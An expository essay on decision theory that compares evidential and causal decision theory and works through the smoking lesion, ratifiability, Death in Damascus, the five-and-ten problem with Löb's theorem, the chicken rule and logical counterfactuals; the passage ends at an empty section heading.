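An agent's credences about its own acts, if it has them while deciding, are evidence about anything correlated with its choice, such as a forecast that someone has already made. As the agent becomes surer of what it will do, its other beliefs change, and a different act may look best. Self-knowledge can make EDT and CDT agree, but it can also leave an agent in a position where, whichever act it settles on, another then looks better.

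### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The earlier example of a gene that causes both cancer and the urge to smoke is usually called the *smoking lesion*, because some versions have a brain lesion in place of the gene. Suppose that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does, and that the gene affects smoking only by making an urge to smoke more likely. In a population of 1,000 people, the numbers might be as follows:

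| | Smokes, has gene | Smokes, no gene | Abstains, has gene | Abstains, no gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge | 120 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| No urge | 2 | 36 | 38 | 684 |

Of the 218 smokers, 122 (56%) have the gene, as do 78 (10%) of the 782 abstainers. Suppose smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100. Under EDT, someone who knows only these totals should abstain, because her expected utility is about 10 − 56 = −46 if she smokes and about −10 if she abstains. Under CDT she should smoke, because smoking adds 10 whether or not she has the gene.

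Now suppose she notices she has the urge. Of the 240 people with the urge, two thirds have the gene, and the share is the same among those who smoke (120 of 180) and those who abstain (40 of 60). Smoking now scores −56.7 and abstaining −66.7, so smoking is also the better choice under EDT. If she notices she has no urge, smoking scores 4.7 and abstaining −5.3, so smoking is still better. Once she knows whether she has the urge, she learns nothing more about her genes from her act. Statisticians say that the urge *screens off* the act from the gene.

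This argument is called the *tickle defence* of EDT, after the idea that a person could feel the common cause at work as a kind of tickle. People don't always feel such a thing, so the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a more general version in the early 1980s. In place of an urge he used a *metatickle*, a proposition about what the agent believes and desires. His argument runs roughly as follows:

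1. If an act is evidence of something that it neither causes nor results from, the two have a common cause.
2. A common cause makes a rational agent perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires on which that act comes out best.
3. The agent knows this, and she knows her own beliefs and desires.
4. Given that knowledge, her act is no further evidence about the common cause.
5. EDT therefore recommends the same act as CDT.

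In Newcomb's problem, the common cause is whatever the predictor based the forecast on. If this cause can influence the agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what those are, then taking one box is no longer evidence that the million is there. An agent that follows EDT should then take both boxes.

The defence fails if the cause can bypass the agent's beliefs and desires, for instance if the gene also makes people light cigarettes absent-mindedly. It also fails for someone who cannot tell what she wants, like the person who knew only the totals.

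Complete self-knowledge causes a different problem. In the table, a quarter of the people with the urge abstain, so someone who knows she has the urge could still do either act. But an agent who knows all her beliefs and desires and her decision rule can predict her choice, as in Levi's argument from vacuity, and EDT cannot evaluate the act she has ruled out. The metatickle must therefore provide enough information to screen off her act without revealing which act she will choose.

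Huttegger objects that Eells's basic argument also leaves unclear which beliefs and desires make up the metatickle. They might be the ones the agent starts with or ones she acquires while deliberating. Jeffrey thought they were the ones she has at the end of deliberation, since she acts on those.

### Ratifiability

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey turned this idea into a requirement on choices. He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it. With dA again standing for a decision to do A, an act A is *ratifiable* if, for every alternative B,

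U(A | dA) ≥ U(B | dA).

The right-hand side is the desirability of doing B after deciding on A, which could happen through a slip or a last-minute interruption. Jeffrey required an agent to choose an act that still looks best when she supposes she has decided on it.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor forecasts the agent's decision with 95% reliability, and that slips are rare and unrelated to the forecast. The expected values are then:

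| | Takes the opaque box alone | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on the opaque box alone | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| Has decided on both boxes | $50,000 | $51,000 |

An agent who has decided to take one box is confident that the million is there, so it would expect to be $1,000 better off taking both. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, because an agent who has decided to do so still prefers it. With the ratifiability requirement added, EDT recommends the same choice as CDT, because the requirement compares acts within a row of the table, whereas ordinary EDT in effect compares the top-left cell with the bottom-right cell.

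Jeffrey changed his mind about Newcomb's problem several times, as Spohn notes, and later gave up ratifiability as a solution. The main difficulty for ratifiability is Bas van Fraassen's version of the prisoners' dilemma, which *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses. Each prisoner thinks that he might fail to carry out his decision, and that if he slips, the other probably will too, though neither slip causes the other. A slip doesn't come from a prisoner's beliefs and desires, so knowing those beliefs and desires can't screen off the correlation between the slips.

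The payoffs used earlier for the twins show the effect on ratifiability. Suppose the prisoners are certain to make the same decision, each slips 1% of the time, and if one slips, the other also slips with probability 0.9. A prisoner who has decided to defect expects about 1 from defecting, because the other almost certainly defects too. If he slips and cooperates, the other has probably slipped as well, so he expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Defecting is therefore not ratifiable. A prisoner who has decided to cooperate expects about 2 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from slipping, so cooperating is ratifiable. Requiring ratifiability therefore leads to cooperation here, although Jeffrey wanted it to lead to defection.

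Ratifiability gives the causal answer only when an agent's slips, in which she decides on one act but does another, are unrelated to anything else that matters. It also requires that slips be possible. If she is certain to carry out her decisions, then "she decides on A and does B" has probability 0 and is left out of Jeffrey's ranking.

### Deliberation as a feedback loop

Brian Skyrms studied how an agent's credences change while it deliberates, whereas ratifiability compares finished decisions. The agent starts with some credence for each act, works out which act is currently best, and becomes somewhat more confident that it will perform that act. Its new credences are evidence about the world, so it recalculates which act is best and adjusts them again.

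Skyrms used this model to test whether an agent that follows EDT and deliberates in the way Eells and Jeffrey described would end up taking both boxes. Let x be its credence that it will take both, and let D be the difference between the probability of the million given one box and given both. Then

value of one box − value of both boxes = 1,000,000 × D − 1,000.

The agent leans towards one box as long as D is above 0.001. If D never changes, the agent becomes certain that it will take one box. Skyrms therefore modelled the metatickle by assuming that D shrinks to 0 as the agent becomes certain of either act.

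For example, let D = 3.6 × x × (1 − x), which is 0.9 when the agent is evenly undecided. From there, the agent leans towards taking one box, so x falls. D falls with it, reaching 0.001 when x is about 0.0003. If x fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and x would rise again. The agent therefore stays 99.97% confident that it will take one box but never becomes certain. It ends up certain of taking both boxes only if x starts above about 0.9997. Even if self-knowledge would remove the evidence at the end of deliberation, an agent that follows EDT may never reach that end.

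Eells replied that an agent also feels some urgency to decide, which would move it out of such states. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of the agent's preferences, so Eells was proposing a new decision theory. In Skyrms's model, D vanishes only when the agent is nearly certain what it will do, but an agent might learn all there is to learn about its own inclinations and still be undecided. Huttegger therefore assumes that D shrinks as deliberation goes on, whatever the agent's act credences are, and never grows back. Once D falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better from then on. From almost every starting point, the agent becomes certain that it will take both.

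The repair assumes that the agent expects its act to provide no further evidence once it has finished deliberating. Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT can still disagree when an agent expects not to be fully effective, as with van Fraassen's prisoners. The assumption is also doubtful if the predictor has run an exact copy of the agent's deliberation, because the copy has learned whatever the agent learns about its inclinations, and their choices still match.

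### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows CDT prefers taking both boxes whatever it expects to do. In other problems, its preference depends on how likely it thinks it is to choose each option. The best-known example is *Death in Damascus*. According to Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019), Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced both this problem and CDT in the same 1978 paper.

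A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he will die if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already forecast which city the traveller will be in and chosen that city. Suppose that the forecast is right 90% of the time, whichever city the traveller chooses, and that he cares only about surviving.

Under EDT the two cities are equally good, since his chance of survival is 0.1 given either choice. Under CDT, what matters is how likely he now thinks it is that Death is in each city. Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. The probability that Death is there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so the causal chances of survival are

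- in Aleppo: 0.9 − 0.8p
- in Damascus: 0.1 + 0.8p.

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Survival in Aleppo | Survival in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Neither going to Aleppo nor staying in Damascus is ratifiable. Whichever city the traveller decides on, he should expect to find Death there and wish he were choosing the other. If he became certain each time that he would take the act that looked better, he would switch between the two forever.

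He can settle on a value of p if he changes his mind gradually. Suppose that at each step he raises p by a quarter of the difference between the two survival chances. At p = 0.2, the chances are 0.74 and 0.26, so p rises by 0.12 to 0.32. The next values of p are 0.392 and about 0.435, and they continue towards 0.5. The two chances are equal only at p = 0.5, so that is the only value at which he has no reason to adjust p further.

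In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) builds a general theory on this process. He starts from what he calls Piaf's maxim, which rules out any decision that a rational person can predict she will later regret. On his *deliberational decision theory*, a rational agent ends her deliberation with credences that her updating rule leaves unchanged. He uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that at least one such set of credences exists if there are finitely many acts and situations, and small changes in the old credences produce only small changes in the new ones. If there are several such sets, he adds, an ideally rational agent has one with the highest utility.

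The resting point need not be in the middle. In an example from Andy Egan that Arntzenius discusses, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, since he would then die too, and not pressing it is worth 0. Johnny thinks that if he presses it he is 90% likely to be a psychopath, and that if he doesn't he certainly isn't one. If q is his credence that he will press the button, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9q, so pressing has a causal expected utility of

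0.9q × (−100) + (1 − 0.9q) × 10 = 10 − 99q.

Pressing looks good while q is near 0, but terrible once he is confident that he will press. The two acts are equally good when q = 10/99, or about 0.1.

### What an undecided agent does

The traveller can stably hold a credence of 0.5, but he still has to be in one of the two cities tomorrow.

Game theorists would call his final state a *mixed decision*, which usually means a decision to perform each act with a certain probability. Arntzenius rejects that reading because people seldom have a randomizing device that could determine their acts. Someone who had one would face a different problem, with every setting of the device as a further option. He tentatively holds that a mixed decision is just having certain credences about one's acts at the end of deliberation. He admits that this is odd, since his theory then evaluates an agent's credences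 about its acts but not the acts themselves. Schwarz contrasts this with a view he has used himself, that indecision is a psychological state in which some chancy process below the level of the agent's reasoning selects the act.

The traveller's chance of survival depends on how he breaks the tie. If he tosses a coin that Death could not have foreseen, he survives with probability 0.5. If Death's forecast is 90% reliable for whatever he ends up doing, he survives with probability 0.1. Because he knows this, his overall credence that he will survive is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. CDT still gives each city a score of 0.5, because it treats Death's location as independent of where the traveller goes. Reaching the resting point therefore removes his preference between the cities without making him any safer.

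Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that in many of these cases the appeal to mixed decisions depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. He tentatively prefers a proposal of Joyce's that involves similar deliberation. Joyce holds that a fully rational choice has to use all the available information, including what the agent learns from its own deliberation. The traveller therefore has to choose when p is 0.5. Both cities are then equally good, so CDT permits either. Huttegger reports that Armendt allows an agent to stop sooner if deliberating is costly or time runs out. A traveller who had to stop at p = 0.32 would go to Aleppo.

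Equilibrium determines what the traveller should believe while he deliberates, but it gives him no reason to choose one city over the other. That seems acceptable in a symmetrical case, although he will still regret his choice as soon as he sets out, because setting out is new evidence of where Death is. It is less satisfying in Johnny's case. At equilibrium, pressing the button is exactly as good for him as not pressing it, so a theory that permits either act permits him to press. People who think pressing would be foolish will not accept this appeal to equilibrium as a defence of CDT.

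Some problems may have no resting point. Arntzenius's proof does not cover a predictor whose behaviour changes abruptly with the agent's credences, such as one who pays only agents who remain undecided. Schwarz thinks an agent should be undecided when no act is ratifiable, but he writes on his blog that in some decision problems no state of indecision is stable either, and that he isn't sure what to say about them. Khan takes a different approach in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), extending Huttegger's model of deliberation to unstable problems like the traveller's.

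### Putting the decision into the model

In all these models, the agent's act is evidence about the forecast, but the agent's decision does not cause the forecast. Spohn changes the second assumption in his causal argument for taking one box. He draws diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and calls them *reflexive* when they include the agent's decision as well as the act.

A version of Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* illustrates the idea. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scan will reveal whether she has the intention, and she gets the money whether or not she then drinks. But by noon she will have no reason to drink, and since she can foresee this, she seems unable to form the intention.

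Spohn argues that the answer depends on when she decides. If she decides at noon, her decision affects only whether she drinks, so she should refuse. If she decides before midnight, her decision affects both the result of the scan and whether she drinks. Deciding to drink then brings her $10,000 and a few hours of illness, which is the better result. She carries out her decision at noon because, for Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider.

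The same distinction separates his treatment of Newcomb's problem from Eells's:

- In Eells's diagram, some unknown factor causes both the forecast and the decision, and the decision causes the act. Deciding on one box does not affect the forecast, so the agent should take both.
- In Spohn's diagram, the decision itself causes both the forecast and the act. Deciding on one box makes it likely that the million is there, so the agent should decide on one box and then take it.

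Spohn removes the decision from the diagram to recover an ordinary decision problem. Because the decision was a common cause of the act and the forecast, he replaces it with an arrow from the act to the forecast. This arrow only represents the effect of the missing decision, though it appears to run backwards in time. Removing the decision also removes the agent's credences about the act it is now deciding on, so Spohn can keep his old view that these credences play no part in choosing it.

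Spohn's theory differs from EDT because it counts the evidence an act provides only when that evidence comes from the effects of the agent's own decision. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person with the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking, he thinks a rational person should not have the desire and so should not smoke.

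This makes the recommendation depend on whether the decision came before the forecast. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, so Spohn has to suppose that the agent was committed to one box all along. This supposition is less strange for a program whose code settles its choice in advance than it is for a person. But if the predictor read the code before the program ran, the forecast was based on the code and not on the later decision. Spohn's argument then works only if the code counts as already containing the commitment.

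### Whether a self-knowing agent can face the smoking lesion

Demski argues that an agent that knows it follows CDT cannot be in the situation the smoking lesion describes. CDT always recommends smoking, so if all 1,000 people in the table followed it, all would smoke. The share of smokers with the gene would then be 20%, the same as in the whole population, so smoking would be no evidence of the gene. A person who knows she follows CDT must therefore reject the statistics or think they don't apply to her.

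Demski distinguishes a moment of choice, with its beliefs, values and available acts, from a full decision problem, which must specify what happens when an agent follows a given decision procedure. The problem is *calibrated* for that procedure if the beliefs it gives the agent match the resulting frequencies. The smoking lesion is not calibrated for CDT, so Demski thinks it is unfair to judge CDT by its recommendation there. Newcomb's problem does better because the predictor can forecast any procedure by running it, and an agent that knows it will take both boxes correctly expects the opaque box to be empty.

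EDT evaluates an act by conditioning on it, but a calibrated agent gives probability 0 to any act it is sure not to perform, which makes conditioning on that act a problem. If everyone followed EDT and abstained from smoking, for example, there would be no smokers from whom to calculate the probability of the gene given smoking.

Lewis took the opposite view in 1981. He granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought that decision theory should also apply to people who fall short of that. The person who knows only the totals in the table falls short, because she can't tell whether she has the urge and doesn't know what rule she follows. EDT recommends that she abstain, which leaves her 10 worse off and does nothing to protect her from cancer.

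The disagreement is partly about what a decision theory is for. Lewis wants good advice for people as they are, while someone designing an agent has no reason to build in false beliefs about its own behaviour. Demski accepts that calibration is an idealization, since real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances and may be unable to inspect their own reasoning. He would eventually replace it with guarantees about what an agent can learn. An agent that cannot inspect its reasoning can still observe its behaviour over time, which he thinks is enough for the tickle defence. Lewis's objection still applies to an agent that faces such a choice for the first time and has no record of its own behaviour to learn from.

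## What goes wrong when an agent can prove what it will do

An agent that can read its own source code may be able to prove what its program will return before it acts, without any record of its past behaviour. Every other act then has probability 0, and the conditional probabilities that EDT needs for those acts become 0/0.

The missing values would do no harm if the agent always compared its acts before becoming certain of its choice. Herrmann's agent, who can take ten dollars or five, is certain she will take the ten because ten is better. But an agent can also prove that it will take the five before comparing the two, and take the five because of that proof.

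### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant present this case as two short programs. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The world program U runs the agent program A and pays out whatever it takes:

```
U:  if A = 10, return 10
    if A = 5, return 5
```

The agent program searches for proofs about what each act leads to:

```
A:  for a fixed time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
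        "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)",
        where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Each program refers to the other, and A also refers to itself. This is possible through *quining*, in which a program rebuilds its own full source code from a coded description it contains. The program can then reason about that code as it would about any other text. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about what programs return.

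The arrow stands for *material implication*. "A = 10 → U = 0" is false only if A returns 10 and U returns something other than 0. So if A returns 5, both that sentence and "A = 10 → U = 1,000,000" are true. *Spurious Counterfactuals* notes that an agent that knows it goes left can likewise deduce that going right would bring it −10.

If the search lasts long enough, A takes the five. This is surprising, because anyone can prove from U's code that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, and a proof with x > y seems impossible.

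### Löb's theorem and the proof that the agent takes the five

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". The theorem states that if the formal system proves □P → P, then it proves P. In symbols,

□(□P → P) → □P.

An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so □P → P is true for every P. But the system can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb found the theorem while answering him, and it implies that such a sentence is provable.

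The proof relies on three properties of provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists:

- If the system proves P, it proves □P.
- The system proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- The system proves □P → □□P.

Now suppose the system proves □P → P. By the same kind of self-reference that the programs use, there is a sentence L that is provably equivalent to □L → P. If L is provable, then so are □L → P and □L, which means P is provable. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P. Together with □P → P, this gives □L → P, which is equivalent to L, so the system proves L. It therefore also proves □L, and P follows.

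For the agent, let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A's search eventually finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the two source codes, so the formal system can carry it out and prove □P → P.
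6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. A finds the proof and takes the five.

Step 2 assumes that A's search is long enough, but a real program has limited time. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. He uses it to show that programs that can write proofs about each other can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem also limits how far an agent can trust a successor's proofs.

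Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a *spurious proof*, although it contains no mistake. The agent takes the five because it can prove that taking the ten would get it nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the five.

A mirror-image argument for the ten fails at step 2 with this program. Let Q be the sentence that the ten leads to 10 and the five to 0. Finding a proof of Q would not make A take the ten, because A takes the ten only if it finds no proof with x > y.

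### Why the order of the search matters

This program treats its two acts differently, since it takes the ten by default and needs a proof to take the five. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies agents that treat their acts alike. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses whole policies, but here a policy is a single act.) For each act, the agent goes through the possible results in a fixed order and records the first one that the act provably leads to. It then takes the act with the highest recorded result. To check whether a proof exists, the agent uses a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that always answers this question correctly.

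If it is provable that the agent won't take the ten, then it is also provable that taking the ten gives any result whatsoever, and the agent records the first result it tries. Otherwise it records the true result. The same holds for the five. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true results and on the first result it tries for each act. In the five-and-ten problem, with ties going to the ten, the agent takes the five exactly when the first result it tries for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first result it tries for the five.

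| First result tried for the five | First result tried for the ten | Recorded for the five | Recorded for the ten | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Five |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Ten |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 10 | Ten |

In the first row, suppose it is provable that the agent won't take the ten. The agent then records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it takes the five. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent won't take the ten. In the second row, a similar argument proves that the agent won't take the five. It makes the right choice, but only because it has a spurious proof that the five is worthless. The agent records both results correctly only in the third row.

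This happens only if the agent knows the order in which it searches for proofs. It must be able to infer from the existence of a spurious proof that it will find that proof before the honest one. Benson-Tilsen notes that if every agent could make this inference for every act, an agent could prove both that it takes the five and that it takes the ten, which is a contradiction.

Searching for short proofs first, and acting on the first one that compares the two acts, works in the original problem because the honest proof is very short. It can fail in other problems because a spurious proof can be short too. Vladimir Slepnev constructed such a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). In his world, the agent gets 5 for act 1 and 10 for anything else. A separate program gives the agent a proof, and the agent performs an act if the proof is valid and shows that the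 act is best. Slepnev uses Löb's theorem to write a program that supplies a valid proof that act 1 is best, so the agent performs act 1. If the world carries out a long calculation before it returns the 10, the honest proof becomes longer because it has to cover the whole calculation, while the spurious proof can leave the calculation out and stays about the same length.

Searching longer for proofs does not help either, because "A = 10 → U = 0" is true and so no other true sentence contradicts it. Experience doesn't help, since the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what would have happened if it had. Demski and Garrabrant find the same pattern outside formal proof, where an agent with a low estimate of an action's value doesn't take that action, and so never gets the evidence that would have raised the estimate.

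### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy called *playing chicken with the universe*. Before working out what its actions would lead to, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

An agent with a sound proof system never has to carry out this perverse-sounding rule. If the system proved that the agent would not take the ten, the agent would take it, and the proven statement would be false. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* explains that the rule keeps the assumption "I do this act" plausible, however foolish the act, because any attempt to dismiss it early would defeat itself.

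The rule provably leads to the best act under these conditions:

- The formal system proves only true statements.
- The agent has a halting oracle, so it misses no proof.
- The payoff depends only on which act the agent performs, and the system can prove what each act leads to.

Suppose, for example, that the system proved that taking the ten leads to 0. By the last condition, it also proves that taking the ten leads to 10. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't take the ten, so the system also proves that the agent doesn't take it. The agent then takes the ten, which contradicts the first condition. The system therefore proves only the true result for each act, and the agent compares 5 with 10.

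The agent in Benson-Tilsen's model can get the same protection by starting every search with a result at least as high as any possible one, as in the third row of the table. He proves that no other search order guarantees the best act whatever the payoffs are. He still finds this rule unappealing because the agent deliberately undermines its self-knowledge, and because it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code.

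*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that the rule looks for proofs about the act but misses proofs about things correlated with it. Imagine an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. From scans of its brain, one might prove that it will picture a five without first proving what it will choose. Choosing the ten would require it to picture a ten, so supposing that it chooses the ten leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. The objection fails for an agent with a halting oracle, because the same premises prove that the agent will not choose the ten, and the rule catches every such proof, however indirect. An agent with a limited search could miss that proof and still find the false payoff.

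A harder case arises when the payoff depends on what is provable. Suppose that the five pays 5, and that the ten pays 10 unless it is provable that the agent won't take it, in which case the ten pays 0. A program that always takes the ten gets 10, but an agent that plays chicken takes the five. By another use of Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that it would take the ten only if the chicken rule forced it to. The rule would force it only if there were a proof that it won't take the ten, and then the ten would pay 0. The agent's reasoning is valid, but it concerns a situation in which a false statement is provable in arithmetic, so it doesn't help the agent judge what it would actually get by taking the ten.

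Soares and Fallenstein describe a different limit. Their version of the agent starts with the best outcome, works down, and performs the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. This version includes the chicken rule, so it works when the agent evaluates its own acts. But suppose the agent evaluates a program that always outputs "Low", when "High" would have scored 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. The agent can prove that the program outputs neither "High" nor "Medium", so it can also prove that each of them leads to the best outcome, and it may recommend "Medium". Nothing blocks this spurious proof, because the program being evaluated doesn't follow the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

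One could also keep the agent's source code out of the system that searches for proofs. The system then can't predict what the agent will do, so the argument from Löb's theorem no longer applies. A comment in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observes that this restores a barrier between the decision process and everything else. Such an agent is dualistic again, and it could no longer work out that a copy of its code elsewhere will choose as it does.

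### Uncertainty about one's own hardware

A program may know its source code perfectly and still be unsure whether its hardware will run the code correctly. It would then never be certain what it would do, and the 0/0 would not arise.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this is not enough. An agent that is 95% confident it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the whole spurious argument on the assumption that it does. And even where uncertainty gives every act a value, that value may be wrong.

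Their example of the second problem is an agent whose circuits a cosmic ray might damage. Suppose it can turn left, which is worth 1 to a healthy agent, or right, which is worth 10. A healthy agent always turns left. With probability 0.001 a cosmic ray damages the circuits. A damaged agent turns right, and damage leaves it with −100 whichever way it turns. Then

- P(right) = 0.001
- P(damaged | right) = 0.001 / 0.001 = 1
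- value of right, given that it turns right = −100
- value of left, given that it turns left = 1.

An agent that follows EDT turns left, even though a healthy agent would get 9 more by turning right. Its low estimate of the value of turning right is accurate because only damaged agents in its world turn right, but that is true only because healthy agents rely on the estimate and turn left. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the error to confusing what would follow from an act with what might cause the agent to perform it.

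CDT avoids the error here because it treats the damage as independent of the turn. Turning right scores 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−100) = 9.89, and turning left scores 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899. To calculate these scores, the agent needs a causal model in which the turn is a separate variable.

The example shows a limit of the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which ranks only propositions with positive probability. That restriction ensures that every act in the ranking has a desirability, but it doesn't ensure that the desirability is a sensible guide to action. "I turn right" has probability 0.001 and desirability −100, which correctly measures how bad the news would be. The agent might try a version of the tickle defence by checking its circuits before it chooses. If it finds them intact, turning right is no longer evidence of damage. But then it is certain that it will turn left, so turning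 right has probability 0 and is no longer ranked.

Meulemans and colleagues propose a way to assign consequences to acts that have probability 0. They build the possible relations between the agents' policies into the model, whereas many models in game theory assume that if one agent did something unexpected, the others would keep to their policies. An agent that considers an act it never performs infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one, and predicts how others would respond there. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The method gives every act a value, but for the agent at the turning, the value of turning right depends on which universe it infers. The act is worth 10 if it means that the agent is a healthy program with a different policy, and −100 if it means that the agent is damaged.

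### Forced exploration

A designer can make a working agent try each act occasionally, instead of waiting for a cosmic ray to cause it. *Exploration* means taking an act at random with some small probability, often written ε, to learn its consequences.

Suppose the healthy agent turns right with probability q. The value of turning right, given that it does so, is now

(0.999q × 10 − 0.001 × 100) / (0.999q + 0.001).

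| Probability that a healthy agent turns right | Value of right |
|---|---|
| 0 | −100 |
| 0.005 | about −8.3 |
| 0.02 | about 4.8 |

Right overtakes left once q exceeds about 0.011. With less exploration, damaged agents still make too many of the right turns, so the amount of exploration must be large compared with the risk it is meant to outweigh.

The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. If it could prove that it was not about to explore, it would again be certain of its act and could be misled by spurious proofs. It could also treat exploratory acts as a special case and not apply what it learned from them to ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule, similar to playing chicken, that makes the agent do something else if it is too sure what it will do. This works best when the agent faces similar choices many times.

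Even then, exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a rule. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. Suppose the job is worth 50 and a theft adds 10. An agent that steals only as a rare experiment may still get the job, either because the interviewer can't foresee the theft or because she excuses a single anomaly. It therefore records 60 for stealing and 50 for honesty. If it then decides to steal as a rule, the interviewer sees this in the code and doesn't hire it, so it gets nothing.

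No amount of exploration corrects this, because the agent's records, though accurate, describe the results of exploratory thefts, and the agent needs to know the results of a policy of theft. The chicken rule and exploration both restrict what the agent can know about itself, but they don't restrict what the interviewer knows about the agent. Some agents that reason with probabilities fail in similar ways, as in the Troll Bridge problem.

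### Are there correct logical counterfactuals?

None of these repairs settles how the agent should interpret the question of what would happen if it took the ten. One answer is that there are correct *logical counterfactuals*, statements about what would be true if a program returned something other than what it does return, but that nobody has yet found the theory of them.

Soares and Fallenstein take this approach. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, they want the agent to imagine that its algorithm returns "cooperate", and to let the twin's act change along with its own. One could draw a diagram like those causal decision theorists use, with a point for the algorithm and arrows to both acts. But the agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even in another programming language, and handle both a player who copies it only 80% of the time and programs that resemble it without referring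 to it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends a theory of this kind called functional decision theory, concedes that a full statement of the theory needs informative counterfactuals whose starting assumption is logically impossible.

Most accounts of counterfactuals are of little use here. They evaluate "if A were true, B would be true" by looking at possible worlds where A is true, and no possible world contains a program that returns something other than what it actually returns. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) describes a related problem that laws of nature raise for causal decision theory (CDT). On the standard account, if the laws are deterministic and an agent were to act differently, the laws would have been different. Under CDT, she should then not endorse a deterministic theory such as Newtonian physics, however confident she is that it is true. The paper's remedies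 are to add impossible worlds to the account or to use *rigid designators*, terms that refer to the same thing in every possible world.

Adding impossible worlds allows for logical counterfactuals but doesn't specify what those worlds are like. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a program would break by returning 10, and what else would change. They admit that these questions may have no meaningful answer.

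*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, by Jessica Taylor, argues that anyone who reasons about an incoherent world for long enough will reach a contradiction, so an account of logical counterfactuals would have to stop the reasoning at some arbitrary point. Taylor offers two replacements. Under *counterfactual nonrealism*, there are no facts about what the agent would have brought about by acting otherwise, only its uncertainty about what it will do and its belief that it controls this. Under *policy-dependent source code*, imagining a different act means imagining that the agent runs different code, which is logically possible. The second proposal doesn't specify which code to imagine. Often this makes no difference, but it does when someone has read the code, as the security guard's interviewer has.

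Nonrealism fits Herrmann's view that an agent's alternatives reflect what it has yet to learn. It also fits Demski and Garrabrant's observation that the right answer to the five-and-ten problem seems obvious to us because we stand outside it. We have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, so we can swap in a different agent and see what it earns. The agent cannot do this from the inside. Perhaps, then, agents invent their counterfactuals and none of them is correct.

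Demski and Garrabrant don't think this removes the puzzle, because people do take the ten. Someone who knows she will take it may even have absurd beliefs about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the five. Her belief does no harm because it counts against the worse option, whereas the proof-searching agent's equally absurd belief counts against the better one. A theory of choice should explain why people so rarely end up in the agent's position, whether or not counterfactuals are inventions.

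### Is the problem an artefact of how people state it?

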